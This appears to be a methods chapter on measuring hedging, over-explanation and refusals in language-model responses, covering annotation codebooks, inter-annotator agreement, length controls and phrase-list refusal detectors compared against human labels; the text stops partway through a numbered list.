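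- Definition: A hedge is wording that tells the reader that one of the response's own claims may be wrong, or that the model lacks information it needs to answer.
- Unit: Label one sentence at a time, after reading the user's question and the whole response.
- Scale: Give 0 for no hedge, 1 for mild doubt ("probably"), 2 for substantial doubt ("might") and 3 for a guess ("I'm only guessing").
- Codes: Use the table below. Only the first code counts as hedging, but record the others too. A sentence can have more than one code.
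- Unclear cases: If you can't decide after a second reading, choose "unclear" and write down why.

| Code | Use it when the wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a claim | Tells the reader that the claim may be wrong | "The bridge probably opened in 1932." |
| Politeness | Softens a request, a suggestion or a correction | "You might want to check line 3." |
| Approximation | Gives a rough number, degree or frequency that the model states firmly | "About 40 people came." |
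| Stock disclaimer | Would fit almost any answer on the subject | "This is general information, not legal advice." |

Under this entry, "typically" in the earlier example "Trials typically find no effect" is an approximation, because it means that some trials did find an effect, not that the sentence may be wrong. The timetable answer from the previous section, which no hedge list detected, counts as a hedge because it states that the model lacks information.

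*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* defines hedging differently. Its entry gives "often", "largely" and "most" as examples, so it covers some of what the invented entry above codes as approximation. It excludes filler that puts no real limit on certainty, and complete surrender to the other person ("you're completely right") unless the speaker hedges a claim of their own. Because the invented entry records all four codes, a reader who prefers a wider definition can add them up differently without relabelling the text.

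The entry still needs a rule for reports of other people's doubt. Yona and colleagues distinguish "I am uncertain", which describes the model, from "It is uncertain", which describes the state of the evidence. "Historians don't know who built the tower" can be a firm claim about historians. Annotators could label it 0 unless the model also expresses its own doubt, and give it a separate code if the researchers are interested in how models report disagreement.

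### Piloting, labelling and adjudicating

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recommends that researchers first label a small random sample by hand to see how often the codebook's rules give a clear answer. They can then look for harder cases and keep revising the rules until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements.

In a pilot of the entry above, annotators would soon disagree about "Aspirin may cause nausea". One might read it as doubt about whether aspirin causes nausea at all, and another as a firm statement that it affects some people. The researchers could add a rule that "may" counts as an approximation wherever "sometimes" could replace it without changing the meaning. In "The parcel may be at the depot", the swap would change the meaning, so the sentence would still count as a hedge.

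Pilots also show whether the concept needs a clearer definition. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* reports hand labels for 200 random sentences from two collections of texts about genetically modified organisms. The two annotators agreed moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67), but borderline cases led the researchers to call for a more careful definition of hedging in future studies.

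Once the rules are final, annotators should apply them to new responses, because they may remember what the group decided about the pilot responses. They should work independently and not know which model wrote each response. An annotator who expects a model to be cautious may notice more of its hedges, which would bias the comparison. In Chi and colleagues' study, the clinically trained annotators didn't know whether the model had been told to act as a friend, a therapist or neither.

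Adjudication means settling disagreements between annotators, usually through discussion or a third person's decision. Researchers should calculate agreement from the original labels and keep those labels, since the adjudicated set contains no disagreements.

Some projects save money by having only part of the material labelled twice. In the tutoring study, the two annotators reached good agreement during training, and one of them then labelled the rest alone. The agreement measured in training doesn't show whether that annotator kept applying the rules the same way.

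### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of responses that two annotators label the same way. This can be misleading if one label is much more common than the other, because annotators would then often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

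Suppose two annotators label 100 responses. They agree that 5 are hedged and 85 are not. They split on the other 10, with each annotator finding a hedge in five responses where the other finds none. Raw agreement is 90%. Each annotator has labelled 10 responses as hedged and 90 as unhedged, so by chance they would agree on "hedged" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and on "unhedged" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). This gives

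κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which responses contain a hedge. At least one annotator found a hedge in 15 responses, but both found one in only five of them. If they had agreed on 45 hedged and 45 unhedged responses and still disagreed on 10, kappa would have been 0.80.

Kappa values are hard to compare between samples with different mixes of labels. For Rathi and colleagues' three-way labels, Fleiss' kappa was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. About 80% of the expressions that GPT-4o used in Mandarin were strong, and the researchers suspect that the shortage of weak ones, on which annotators usually agree, lowered the figure. The Mandarin annotators may not have been less careful. Readers can check for such effects if researchers publish the full table of labels.

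Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with ordered scales. The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings, and measures how much of their variation comes from differences between the responses rather than from random error or differences between raters.

### Agreement is not validity

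Annotators can agree on labels that are wrong, as with the earlier codebook that counted only "might" and "could". Nakamura and colleagues argue that there is often a trade-off between agreement and validity. A mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but tends to miss part of the concept. Holistic judgment can capture more of it but lowers agreement because it leaves more to the individual annotator.

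The most mechanical way to measure hedging is to count words from a fixed list. At the other extreme, researchers could ask people how tentative a response feels. This would capture irony, contradictions and doubt that builds up over several paragraphs, but one person might react to the tone and another to the evidence.

Researchers can also raise agreement by forcing unclear cases into one category. If annotators had to label every unclear case as unhedged, they would disagree less, but the study would undercount hedges wherever models express doubt in unusual ways.

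Clearer rules don't always narrow a concept, though. Nakamura and colleagues repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Three PhD student authors labelled 100 texts per study, without training or discussing the texts. Alpha ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. For a task about an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

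The three students had seen the texts before and belonged to the team that wrote the new rules, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, because most of the recent language models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed more with the students under the new codebook. But alpha doesn't measure whether the new rules still captured the original study's concept of domestic politics.

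To check whether a codebook has narrowed the meaning of hedging, researchers could give a sample of responses to people who haven't seen the rules and ask them to mark anything that sounds unsure. If these readers keep marking passages that the codebook excludes, the researchers have to either widen the definition or state more clearly that they are measuring something narrower.

### Who should annotate

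Which annotators are suitable depends on the construct. Chi and colleagues compared how lay people and clinically trained annotators labelled chatbot replies to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. The annotators looked for nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what happened or who was to blame.

Two expert annotators from a university's professional counselling programme labelled 60 replies. The researchers also recruited 94 US adults online and collected about three lay ratings for each of 90 replies, including those 60. They tested the lay raters' majority votes against the labels both experts agreed on.

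| Behaviour | Agreement between lay raters (intraclass correlation) | Agreement between experts (weighted kappa) | Share of present behaviours that lay raters found | Share of absent behaviours that lay raters marked absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.29 | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.27 | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close. Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had found. Endorsement can be hard to notice in a warm reply. The model endorsed users' views more when told to act as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found both versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

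The experts are also an imperfect standard, since their agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about equally well, at 0.41, although averaging tends to raise such figures. The lay raters also used an adapted version of the codebook, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from clinical knowledge and how much from the instructions. Giving lay people the experts' codebook and several rounds of practice would help separate the two.

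A researcher who wants to know how confident an answer sounds should ask the people who will read it. A doctor may treat "we cannot exclude a fracture" as routine wording, while a patient may hear a warning, so doctors' labels might not show how confident the answer sounds to patients. Trained annotators are a better choice for finding which sentences express doubt under a detailed codebook. Annotators need to know the medicine to decide whether a medical hedge is justified, but they are then judging the quality of the hedge and not only its presence.

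### When people's judgments are unstable

Some researchers doubt that human ratings always measure a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied ratings of the kind that developers use to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help. One annotator rated this exchange three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

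They also compared people's harmfulness ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 70.8% of cases, the same annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another with the same meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where an annotator had given clearly different scores to identical content. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed another four to failures in the rating process, such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

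People may still be able to label hedging despite these examples. The ratings concerned how good or harmful something was, and often nothing in the text could settle that, whereas an annotator who labels a hedge can point to the words that express doubt. But the more a task relies on a general impression, such as rating how tentative a response feels from 0 to 4, the more the objection applies.

One way to reduce disagreement is to train the annotators. In the tutoring study, annotators reached an alpha above 0.7 after practice, which would be unlikely if they were making up each label on the spot. Training works best when people disagree because the rules are vague. It can't give them a stable opinion when the response they are labelling offers no basis for one, although it can teach them to give the same arbitrary label.

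Using several raters also helps, because their random errors partly cancel out. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Reaching 0.7 would take six raters for soothing, where the lay raters' figure was 0.29, and 27 for endorsing, where it was 0.08.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the inconsistency was more than random noise, but it remains unclear whether excluding these annotators would lead to better-trained models.

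Researchers can check how stable the labels are by showing annotators some of the same responses again after a few weeks. This won't reveal a consistent misunderstanding, such as always labelling politeness as doubt, so it also helps to have annotators explain a sample of their decisions.

Researchers should report the remaining disagreement in their results. In the kappa example, adjudication might give a single figure of 10% hedged responses, but the original labels support a range from 5%, if none of the disputed responses count as hedged, to 15%, if all of them do. Nakamura and colleagues propose such bounds for texts that remain ambiguous under the final codebook. A second model with a range of 20% to 30% hedges more than the first however the disputed cases are settled, but if its range is 8% to 20%, the ranking depends on those cases. A single adjudicated figure for each model would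 hide that dependence. Later sections cover statistical corrections for noisy labels.

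## Over-explanation as length, excess length and labelled passages

Over-explanation is material in a response beyond what the asker needs. Unlike hedging, it has no typical vocabulary that a program could search for, because any sentence can be unnecessary, depending on who asked and what else the response contains. Researchers can measure a response's length, calculate how much longer it is than a minimal answer, count its distinct points, or have people label its passages. These methods are listed roughly in order of how much human judgment they require, from least to most.

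Suppose someone asks two models how to bleed a radiator. One gives a step-by-step answer: "Turn the heating off and let the radiator cool. Hold a cloth under the valve at the top. Turn the valve anticlockwise with the key until air hisses out. Close it when water appears. Then check the boiler's pressure gauge." The other gives a repetitive answer: "To bleed a radiator, you let the trapped air out. Open the valve with the key until water appears. Bleeding works by releasing air that is trapped inside. So, once all the air has escaped, the radiator has been bled."

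Both answers are 40 words long. Every sentence of the step-by-step answer gives a new instruction. The repetitive answer has one instruction, and its last two sentences (21 words) only restate that bleeding a radiator lets the air out.

### Raw length

A program can measure length in words, characters or tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Models split text into tokens in different ways, so words or characters are better for comparing the length of their answers. But a word count does not distinguish between the two radiator answers.

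Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, compared responses from 12 models with reference answers, most of them written by people. On 1,024 questions from each of five collections, the models nearly always wrote longer answers than the references. For questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, while the responses averaged 23 for GPT-4o mini, 395 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1,672 for Phi-3 mini. Phi-3 mini's average is close to the 2,000-token limit at which the researchers cut responses off, so the model probably often failed to stop, which is a different fault from explaining too much.

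Poddar and colleagues wanted to save energy, and length is a good measure for that purpose because the energy a model uses depends largely on how much it writes. Length is a poorer guide to content. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), models answered scientific questions at several levels of complexity. Their answers tended to get longer at the higher levels, but they often contained less jargon and less information.

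### Length beyond a minimal answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. For each prompt they wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that they considered correct, clear and sufficient. A response's score is the number of characters it has beyond the baseline:

YapScore = max(0, *L* − *B*)

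Here *L* is the length of the response and *B* is the length of the baseline. For the question "Who wrote 1984?", the baseline "George Orwell" has 13 characters, so a 113-character response scores 100. A response shorter than the baseline scores 0.

| Category | Prompts | Example prompt | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or unclear input | 60 | ":):):)" | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Short factual question | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
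| One-line coding task | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | "wc -l file.txt" |

The YapIndex is the average of a model's median scores in the three categories. Medians prevent a few very long responses from dominating the result, but they also hide those responses. For example, a model with scores of 0, 0, 10, 900 and 1,000 on five prompts has a median of 10. Borisov and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the longest responses as well.

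The leaderboard has 76 entries, with some models listed both with and without reasoning mode. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest YapIndex, at 22.7 characters, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, at 1,427. Newer models wrote slightly more, but the correlation with release date was 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. These results cover models up to the end of 2025.

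The average can hide large differences between categories. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had almost the same YapIndex (100.7 and 98.0). But on factual questions, GPT-5 wrote a median of 8.5 extra characters and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote 263. On unclear inputs, the medians were 272.5 for GPT-5 and 27 for Grok 4.1 Fast. A developer who wants a model for quick facts would choose GPT-5, but couldn't tell this from the YapIndex alone.

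Subtracting a baseline changes comparisons between models less than one might expect. If two models respond to the same prompt with *L*₁ and *L*₂ characters, and both exceed the baseline, the difference between their scores is

(*L*₁ − *B*) − (*L*₂ − *B*) = *L*₁ − *L*₂

Both scores subtract the same baseline, so they rank the two responses exactly as raw length would. YapBench differs from a plain length count mainly in its prompts, which Borisov and colleagues chose so that almost any extra text is unnecessary. The method can fail on a question that needs a longer answer. If the step-by-step answer were the baseline for the radiator question, both answers would score 0 words, even though the repetitive one leaves out most of the steps.

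Researchers can also divide a response's length by that of a reference answer, as Poddar and colleagues did to group their models. When the baseline is short, small changes in how it is written can change this ratio greatly. Borisov and colleagues give the baseline for the freezing point of water in Celsius as "0°C" in one example and "0" in another. A 147-character response has 144 or 146 extra characters, depending on the baseline, but the ratio is either 49 or 147.

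Both calculations treat extra text the same whether it is true or false. Borisov and colleagues chose tasks easy enough that they expected nearly every model to get them right, and they did not check correctness in their main results. But a model can answer the question correctly and then make a mistake in the extra material. When they asked Grok 4.1 Fast for the smallest planet, it correctly named Mercury. It then added that Pluto is larger in diameter, although it gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km.

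The baselines also depend on an assumption about who is asking. Borisov and colleagues wrote them for "a typical user", shortened them until any further cut would make them wrong or unclear, and revised or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. They don't report how often the reviewers agreed. Removing disputed prompts makes the baselines easier to defend but leaves out the questions on which people's needs differ most.

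Some of the remaining prompts are debatable. For the bare input "42", the researchers treat a short request for clarification as the ideal response. GPT-5.2 mentioned the joke about 42 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and then asked for context. A user who typed the number as a joke might have wanted that reference, though it's unnecessary if the number was typed by accident.

### Counting distinct points

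A response that repeats itself has fewer distinct points than its length suggests. Veldanda, whose Hedging Density Score appeared earlier, also measured "elaboration depth", an estimate of the number of different reasons in an explanation. A program splits each explanation into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists.

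The program compares two embeddings, **u** and **v**, by their cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall magnitude. The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Veldanda's program clusters sentences using a similarity threshold of 0.75, and the elaboration depth is the number of clusters.

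Ideally, this would find five points in the step-by-step radiator answer and two in the repetitive one. In practice, there are several ways to miscount:

- Two sentences can make the same point in different words and fall below 0.75, in which case the program counts the point twice.
- Sentences with opposite meanings, such as "turn the valve clockwise" and "turn the valve anticlockwise", can have very similar embeddings and end up in one cluster.
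- A sentence with three reasons counts as one point, and splitting it into three sentences can raise the count without adding a reason.
- A closing remark such as "I hope this helps!" can form a cluster of its own.

A higher threshold would separate more paraphrases, and a lower one would merge more sentences that only share a subject. Researchers could choose the threshold by having people count the points in a sample of explanations, which Veldanda did not do.

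In Veldanda's results, the number of clusters often changed along with the number of words. Explanations about women averaged 17.3 more words and 1.25 more clusters than those about men. Explanations about people with Muslim names had 14.2 fewer words and 1.55 fewer clusters than those about people with Christian names. These differences work out to about 14 and 9 words per cluster, roughly the length of a sentence, so counting sentences might have given much the same result.

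Even a perfect count of distinct points would not measure over-explanation. In Veldanda's study, more points are good because rejected applicants deserve to know the reasons. But when someone asks which planet is the largest, a response with 10 different facts about Jupiter has nine more than they asked for.

Researchers who only want to measure repetition can use file compression. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divides the size of a compressed response by its original size. Repeated text compresses well, so a lower ratio indicates more repetition. Two training methods produced responses of similar average length, but judging by the ratios, one method's responses were much less repetitive. Compression mainly finds repeated strings of characters, however, so it would probably miss the paraphrases in the radiator answer.

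Another approach is to list the useful points in advance. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses such a checklist and credits each item only once per conversation. In one set of conversations, the redundancy rate rose from 36.2% at the fourth turn to 77.4% at the twelfth, as the models ran out of items to cover. Repetition may not account for the whole rise, since a useful point that isn't on the list also earns no credit. Writing the list requires deciding what the asker needs, which takes more judgment than choosing a similarity threshold.

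### Labelling passages

People can also read a response and label each passage by what it contributes. Poddar and colleagues developed six categories after inspecting 300 responses. Two of them then labelled passages in another 500 responses, sampled evenly from the five question collections and 10 of the models.

| Category | What it contains | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | A concise answer to the question, whether right or wrong | 42% |
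| Additional information | Useful context that the user didn't ask for | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | Material unrelated to the question, including runaway repetition | 18% |
| Explanation | The reasoning or steps behind the answer | 11.5% |
| Conversational additions | Polite remarks and offers of further help | 5.2% |
| Redundant information | Summaries and rephrasings of what the response has already said | About 2% |

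The paper's text gives no share for redundant information, so the last figure is what remains after subtracting the others.

Both authors labelled the first 50 responses, and their agreement was 0.764 on the F-measure. For one category, the F-measure is twice the amount of text both annotators marked, divided by the sum of the amounts each marked. If one annotator marks 30 words as redundant, the other marks 20, and 15 words are in both sets, the F-measure is 2 × 15 / (30 + 20) = 0.6. Poddar and colleagues averaged this value across categories. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the F-measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so 0.764 can't be compared with the kappas for hedging in the previous section.

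The annotators disagreed most about redundancy, the category closest to over-explanation. They had particular trouble when the answer, extra information and repetition were mixed together. For example, if a closing sentence repeated the answer but added a date, one annotator might label the whole sentence redundant, while another might label the date additional information.

The 2% figure may also be too low because the researchers counted repeating patterns of text as irrelevant, not redundant, and generated the responses with a setting that discourages repetition. Someone using a chatbot without that setting might see more repetition.

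Over-explanation makes up about 2% of the text if only redundant information counts, and 58% if everything except the minimal answer counts. Poddar and colleagues note that the extra text can make a response more readable or satisfying, but they argue that models should give minimal answers by default to save energy, and let users ask for more.

The models in the study are now old, and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and early versions of Llama. Much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families, and current models probably produce less irrelevant text. Additional information and explanations may have become more common, since the newer models in the study already wrote more of both than the older ones.

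*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) covers a narrower subject, answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits. Of the models' answers, 65.7% were flagged as redundant and 69.1% as verbose, compared with 4.4% and 5.8% of accepted answers. The redundancy figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% of Poddar and colleagues because it is a share of answers, not of text, and a single redundant sentence could be enough to flag a long answer. "Redundancy" also has a different meaning here, since it refers to offering alternative solutions, which an engineer may be glad to have if the first one fails.

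Poddar and colleagues also tried to automate the labelling by giving GPT-4o detailed definitions of their categories. Its average F1 score was only 0.391, on a measure similar to the one they used for agreement between annotators.

Labels are still worth the effort when a developer wants to know what a shortened response omits. Poddar and colleagues found that telling models to give only the minimal answer cut response length by about 60%. But when they told Gemma 2 9B to leave out conversational remarks, it sometimes left out explanations and useful information too, which a word count would not have shown.

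### The same passage for different askers

One YapBench prompt is about counting the lines in a file. A model might give the command, explain that "-l" makes the program count lines, and mention that the filename will appear after the number. The baseline is the command alone, so the rest counts as excess. Whether the user needs the extra information depends on their experience.

| Passage | A beginner | An experienced programmer |
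|---|---|---|
| The command | Minimal answer | Minimal answer |
| What "-l" does | Explanation that helps them adapt the command | Unnecessary |
| The filename appears after the number | Useful warning about unfamiliar output | Unnecessary, unless another program will read the output |
| Where to type the command (missing from the response) | A gap | No gap |

The same response therefore over-explains for the programmer and under-explains for the beginner. Shortening it would help the programmer but could make it useless to the beginner. A model that gave everyone only the command would get a perfect score on this prompt. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail helps, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being too brief.

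Unnecessary and missing material need separate labels. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), five annotators read 300 replies from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). When a reply failed, they marked the passages that had stopped them and recorded whether the problem was a missing definition, an unclear reference or missing background. They marked an average of 2.1 passages per failed reply. Shortening those replies would probably make some of these problems worse.

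The annotators in that study read each collaboration from the beginning and saw only what the requester would have seen, so they could judge a passage by what the requester already knew. For example, a definition is unnecessary if the requester has used the term correctly three times. If a benchmark contains only single questions, researchers have to describe the asker in the codebook. *ELI-Why* (2025) uses explanations for readers at the elementary school, high school and graduate school levels.

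Researchers can also have annotators label each response several times, for different askers. Suppose model A always writes 100 words, of which a beginner needs 90 and an expert needs 20. Model B writes 90 words for a beginner, who needs 80 of them, and 30 for an expert, who needs 20. Both models give the beginner 10 unnecessary words, but model A gives the expert 80 and model B gives 10. If the annotators labelled responses only for beginners, the researchers would find no difference between the models in unnecessary words.

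### When to control for length

Longer responses have more room for unnecessary material, so comparing only responses of equal length may help, depending on why their lengths would otherwise differ.

Suppose model A's users mostly ask for essays and model B's users mostly ask for facts. Model A's responses will be longer and may well be more repetitive, even if the two models would behave identically on the same prompts. The kind of request is a confounder because it influences the result and differs between the groups. The best solution is to give both models the same prompts. If that is impossible, researchers can compare responses to similar requests.

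Length can also be a mediator, part of the process by which one thing affects another. If an update makes a model write longer responses, and the extra length is repetition, then the update causes over-explanation by making responses longer. Comparing only responses of equal length before and after the update would remove most of the effect the researchers wanted to find.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied how responses change when a user gives a model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They gave eight models the same tasks with and without the role, and a language model used checklists to score most aspects of the responses from 1 to 5. Responses with a role were usually longer, so the researchers controlled for length in two ways. They compared only the pairs in which the response with a role was 0.8 to 1.2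 times as long as the other, and they used a regression on all the pairs to estimate the role's effect at equal length.

The results below are for four Qwen models, whose responses lengthened the most. Each figure is the change in average score when the user assigned a role.

| What the checklist covered | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
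| Complete, usable procedures | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Correctness | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

(The paper's text gives 0.357 and 0.205 as the results for pairs of similar length, but its table lists them as the regression results.)

Ji and colleagues argue that length is a mediator because assigning the role makes the responses longer. Someone deciding whether to add "as a cardiologist" to a prompt should look at the results for all pairs, because they will receive the longer response. The adjusted results are useful for judging whether the role adds expertise beyond what comes with extra length. They suggest that it does, although all four positive effects fell by roughly two-thirds in the regression.

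The adjusted results call for some caution. The pairs of similar length may be unusual, for example because some prompts limit the number of words or sentences. The regression uses all the pairs but assumes a particular relationship between length and score. The language model that scored the responses might also have favoured longer ones regardless of content, in which case adjusting for length would remove some of that bias along with real effects.

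With roles, models were slightly worse at avoiding unsupported details, but the difference almost vanished after adjustment for length. Ji and colleagues conclude that roles lead to more unsupported details mainly because the responses are longer. These details can still do harm, because the user reads the longer response and any invented statistics in it.

Models given a role also followed instructions less often, and length explained almost none of this drop. The researchers had added instructions that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. The odds that a model followed such an instruction were 0.124 times as high with a role as without one, and 0.127 times as high after adjusting for length.

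Controlling for length can also reveal a difference that length had hidden. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared 199 remarks by human project managers with remarks that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same points in the meetings. The model's remarks averaged 38.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the managers' remarks.

Their "lexical elaboration" measure combines the density of names, the share of distinct words and the average word length. It measures vocabulary, so a response could score highly without explaining anything. The model scored higher than the managers, with an effect size of 0.288 (0 means no consistent difference). In the 73 pairs with the most similar lengths, the effect size rose to 0.807.

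Matching the lengths increased the effect, although Khan and colleagues write that response length substantially accounts for the difference. If the model had scored higher only because it wrote more, the effect should have shrunk. It probably grew because short texts repeat fewer words. A 10-word remark may use "the" once, while a 40-word remark may use it four times, which lowers its share of distinct words. The managers' shorter remarks therefore had an advantage on this part of the measure, and matching the lengths removed it.

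The managers' remarks also had a higher density of hedging and empathy words, mainly because of the hedges. The model used slightly more of these words in total (124 against 119), but its remarks were longer. Across all 199 pairs, the effect size for density was 0.203, which was significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (*p* = 0.004). In the 73 matched pairs, the effect size was slightly larger, at 0.231, but it was no longer significant (*p* = 0.048) because there were fewer pairs. The loss of significance is therefore not evidence that length caused the original difference. When researchers control for length by discarding data, they should compare the effect sizes before and after, as well as checking whether the result remains significant.

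## Testing phrase matching against human labels of refusal

A refusal is a response in which a model declines to do some or all of what the user asked. Researchers often detect refusals with a phrase list, which flags any response containing wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method should work better for refusal than for hedging or over-explanation, because models often decline in stock phrases. People also tend to agree on which responses are refusals, so their labels are a more reliable standard for testing a list.

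Researchers also reuse these lists across projects. In 2023, researchers used a list of refusal openings to check whether their attack had made models answer harmful requests. JailbreakBench, a test with harmful and harmless requests, based its refusal detector on that list. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, then started from the JailbreakBench detector. A gap in the original list can therefore affect many later results.

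### Two hundred responses from 32 models

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and tested three refusal detectors on 200 of the responses. Two annotators independently labelled each response as refusal or compliance. They agreed on 90.5% (Cohen's kappa 0.81) and settled the other 19 by discussion. The final labels contained 94 refusals.

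The first detector flags any response that contains at least one of 31 phrases from HarmBench, another test of harmful requests. It matched the final human labels on 77.5% of responses, with a kappa of 0.54, a precision of 93.0% and a recall of 56.4%.

These figures are enough to rebuild the full table. A recall of 56.4% means that the list found 53 of the 94 refusals and missed 41. Those 53 were 93.0% of the responses it flagged, so it flagged 57 in total, four of them wrongly. The list and the annotators both classified the remaining 102 responses as compliance.

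| | People: refusal | People: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List: refusal | 53 | 4 | 57 |
| List: no refusal | 41 | 102 | 143 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The published figures follow from the table:

- Precision = 53 / 57 = 93.0%
- Recall = 53 / 94 = 56.4%
- Observed agreement = (53 + 102) / 200 = 77.5%
- Agreement expected by chance = (0.285 × 0.47) + (0.715 × 0.53) = 51.3%
- Kappa = (0.775 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) = 0.54

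The list flags 57 of 200 responses as refusals (28.5%), while people label 94 as refusals (47%). Someone who wants a few dozen refusals to read could still use the list, since nearly everything it flags is a refusal. But 41 of the 143 responses it doesn't flag (29%) are also refusals.

Quan and colleagues found that most of the missed refusals used indirect language. An invented example is "Let's look at how spiders use venom in the wild instead", which declines the request without any of the usual phrases. Because the sample has only 94 refusals, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 46% to 66%. Even at the upper end, phrase matching would miss about a third of refusals.

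The other two detectors were language models. GPT-4o received no examples, and the SORRY-Bench judge was a smaller model that its developers had trained on human refusal labels. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Refusals found, of 94 | False alarms, of 106 | Accuracy | Kappa | Refusal rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 53 | 4 | 77.5% | 0.54 | 28.5% |
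| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.88 | 43.0% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 90.0% | 0.80 | 50.0% |

GPT-4o classified more responses correctly, but the SORRY-Bench judge came slightly closer to the true refusal rate of 47%. The judge's seven misses offset some of its 13 false alarms, whereas most of GPT-4o's errors were misses. A detector can estimate the rate well while misclassifying many individual responses, but only if its false alarms and misses roughly cancel out. On a set with very few refusals, the SORRY-Bench judge would have little to miss and many chances for false alarms, so it would probably overestimate the rate.

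Quan and colleagues chose the SORRY-Bench judge for their study, partly because it costs almost nothing to run. They also note that its kappa of 0.80 is close to the annotators' 0.81. This comparison makes the judge seem closer to the annotators than it is, because 0.80 measures the judge's agreement with the final labels, while 0.81 measures the two annotators' agreement with each other. If discussion changed only the 19 disputed labels, each dispute was settled against one annotator, so the annotators matched the final labels on about 95% of responses on average, compared with 90% for the judge.

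### Why a list works better on some sets than on others

The share of refusals in a set affects a detector's accuracy and precision, even if the detector is no better or worse at recognising a refusal. Refusals make up 47% of the validation sample, but in the full study the SORRY-Bench judge labelled an average of only about 20% of responses as refusals across the 32 models. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the phrase list kept the same recall and false alarm rate on a set with 20% refusals, its accuracy would rise from 77.5% to 88%, because it rarely mislabels compliant responses and there would be more of them. Its precision would fall from 93% to 79%.

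Wording matters more. Howard and colleagues wanted models to keep refusing harmful requests when users turn up the randomness of their output. Their method has to recognise a refusal from its opening words, so they put considerable effort into their phrase list. They added common refusal openings by hand and then extended the list separately for each of seven models:

1. They collected the model's responses to 1,000 training prompts and had a classifier called WildGuard label the refusals.
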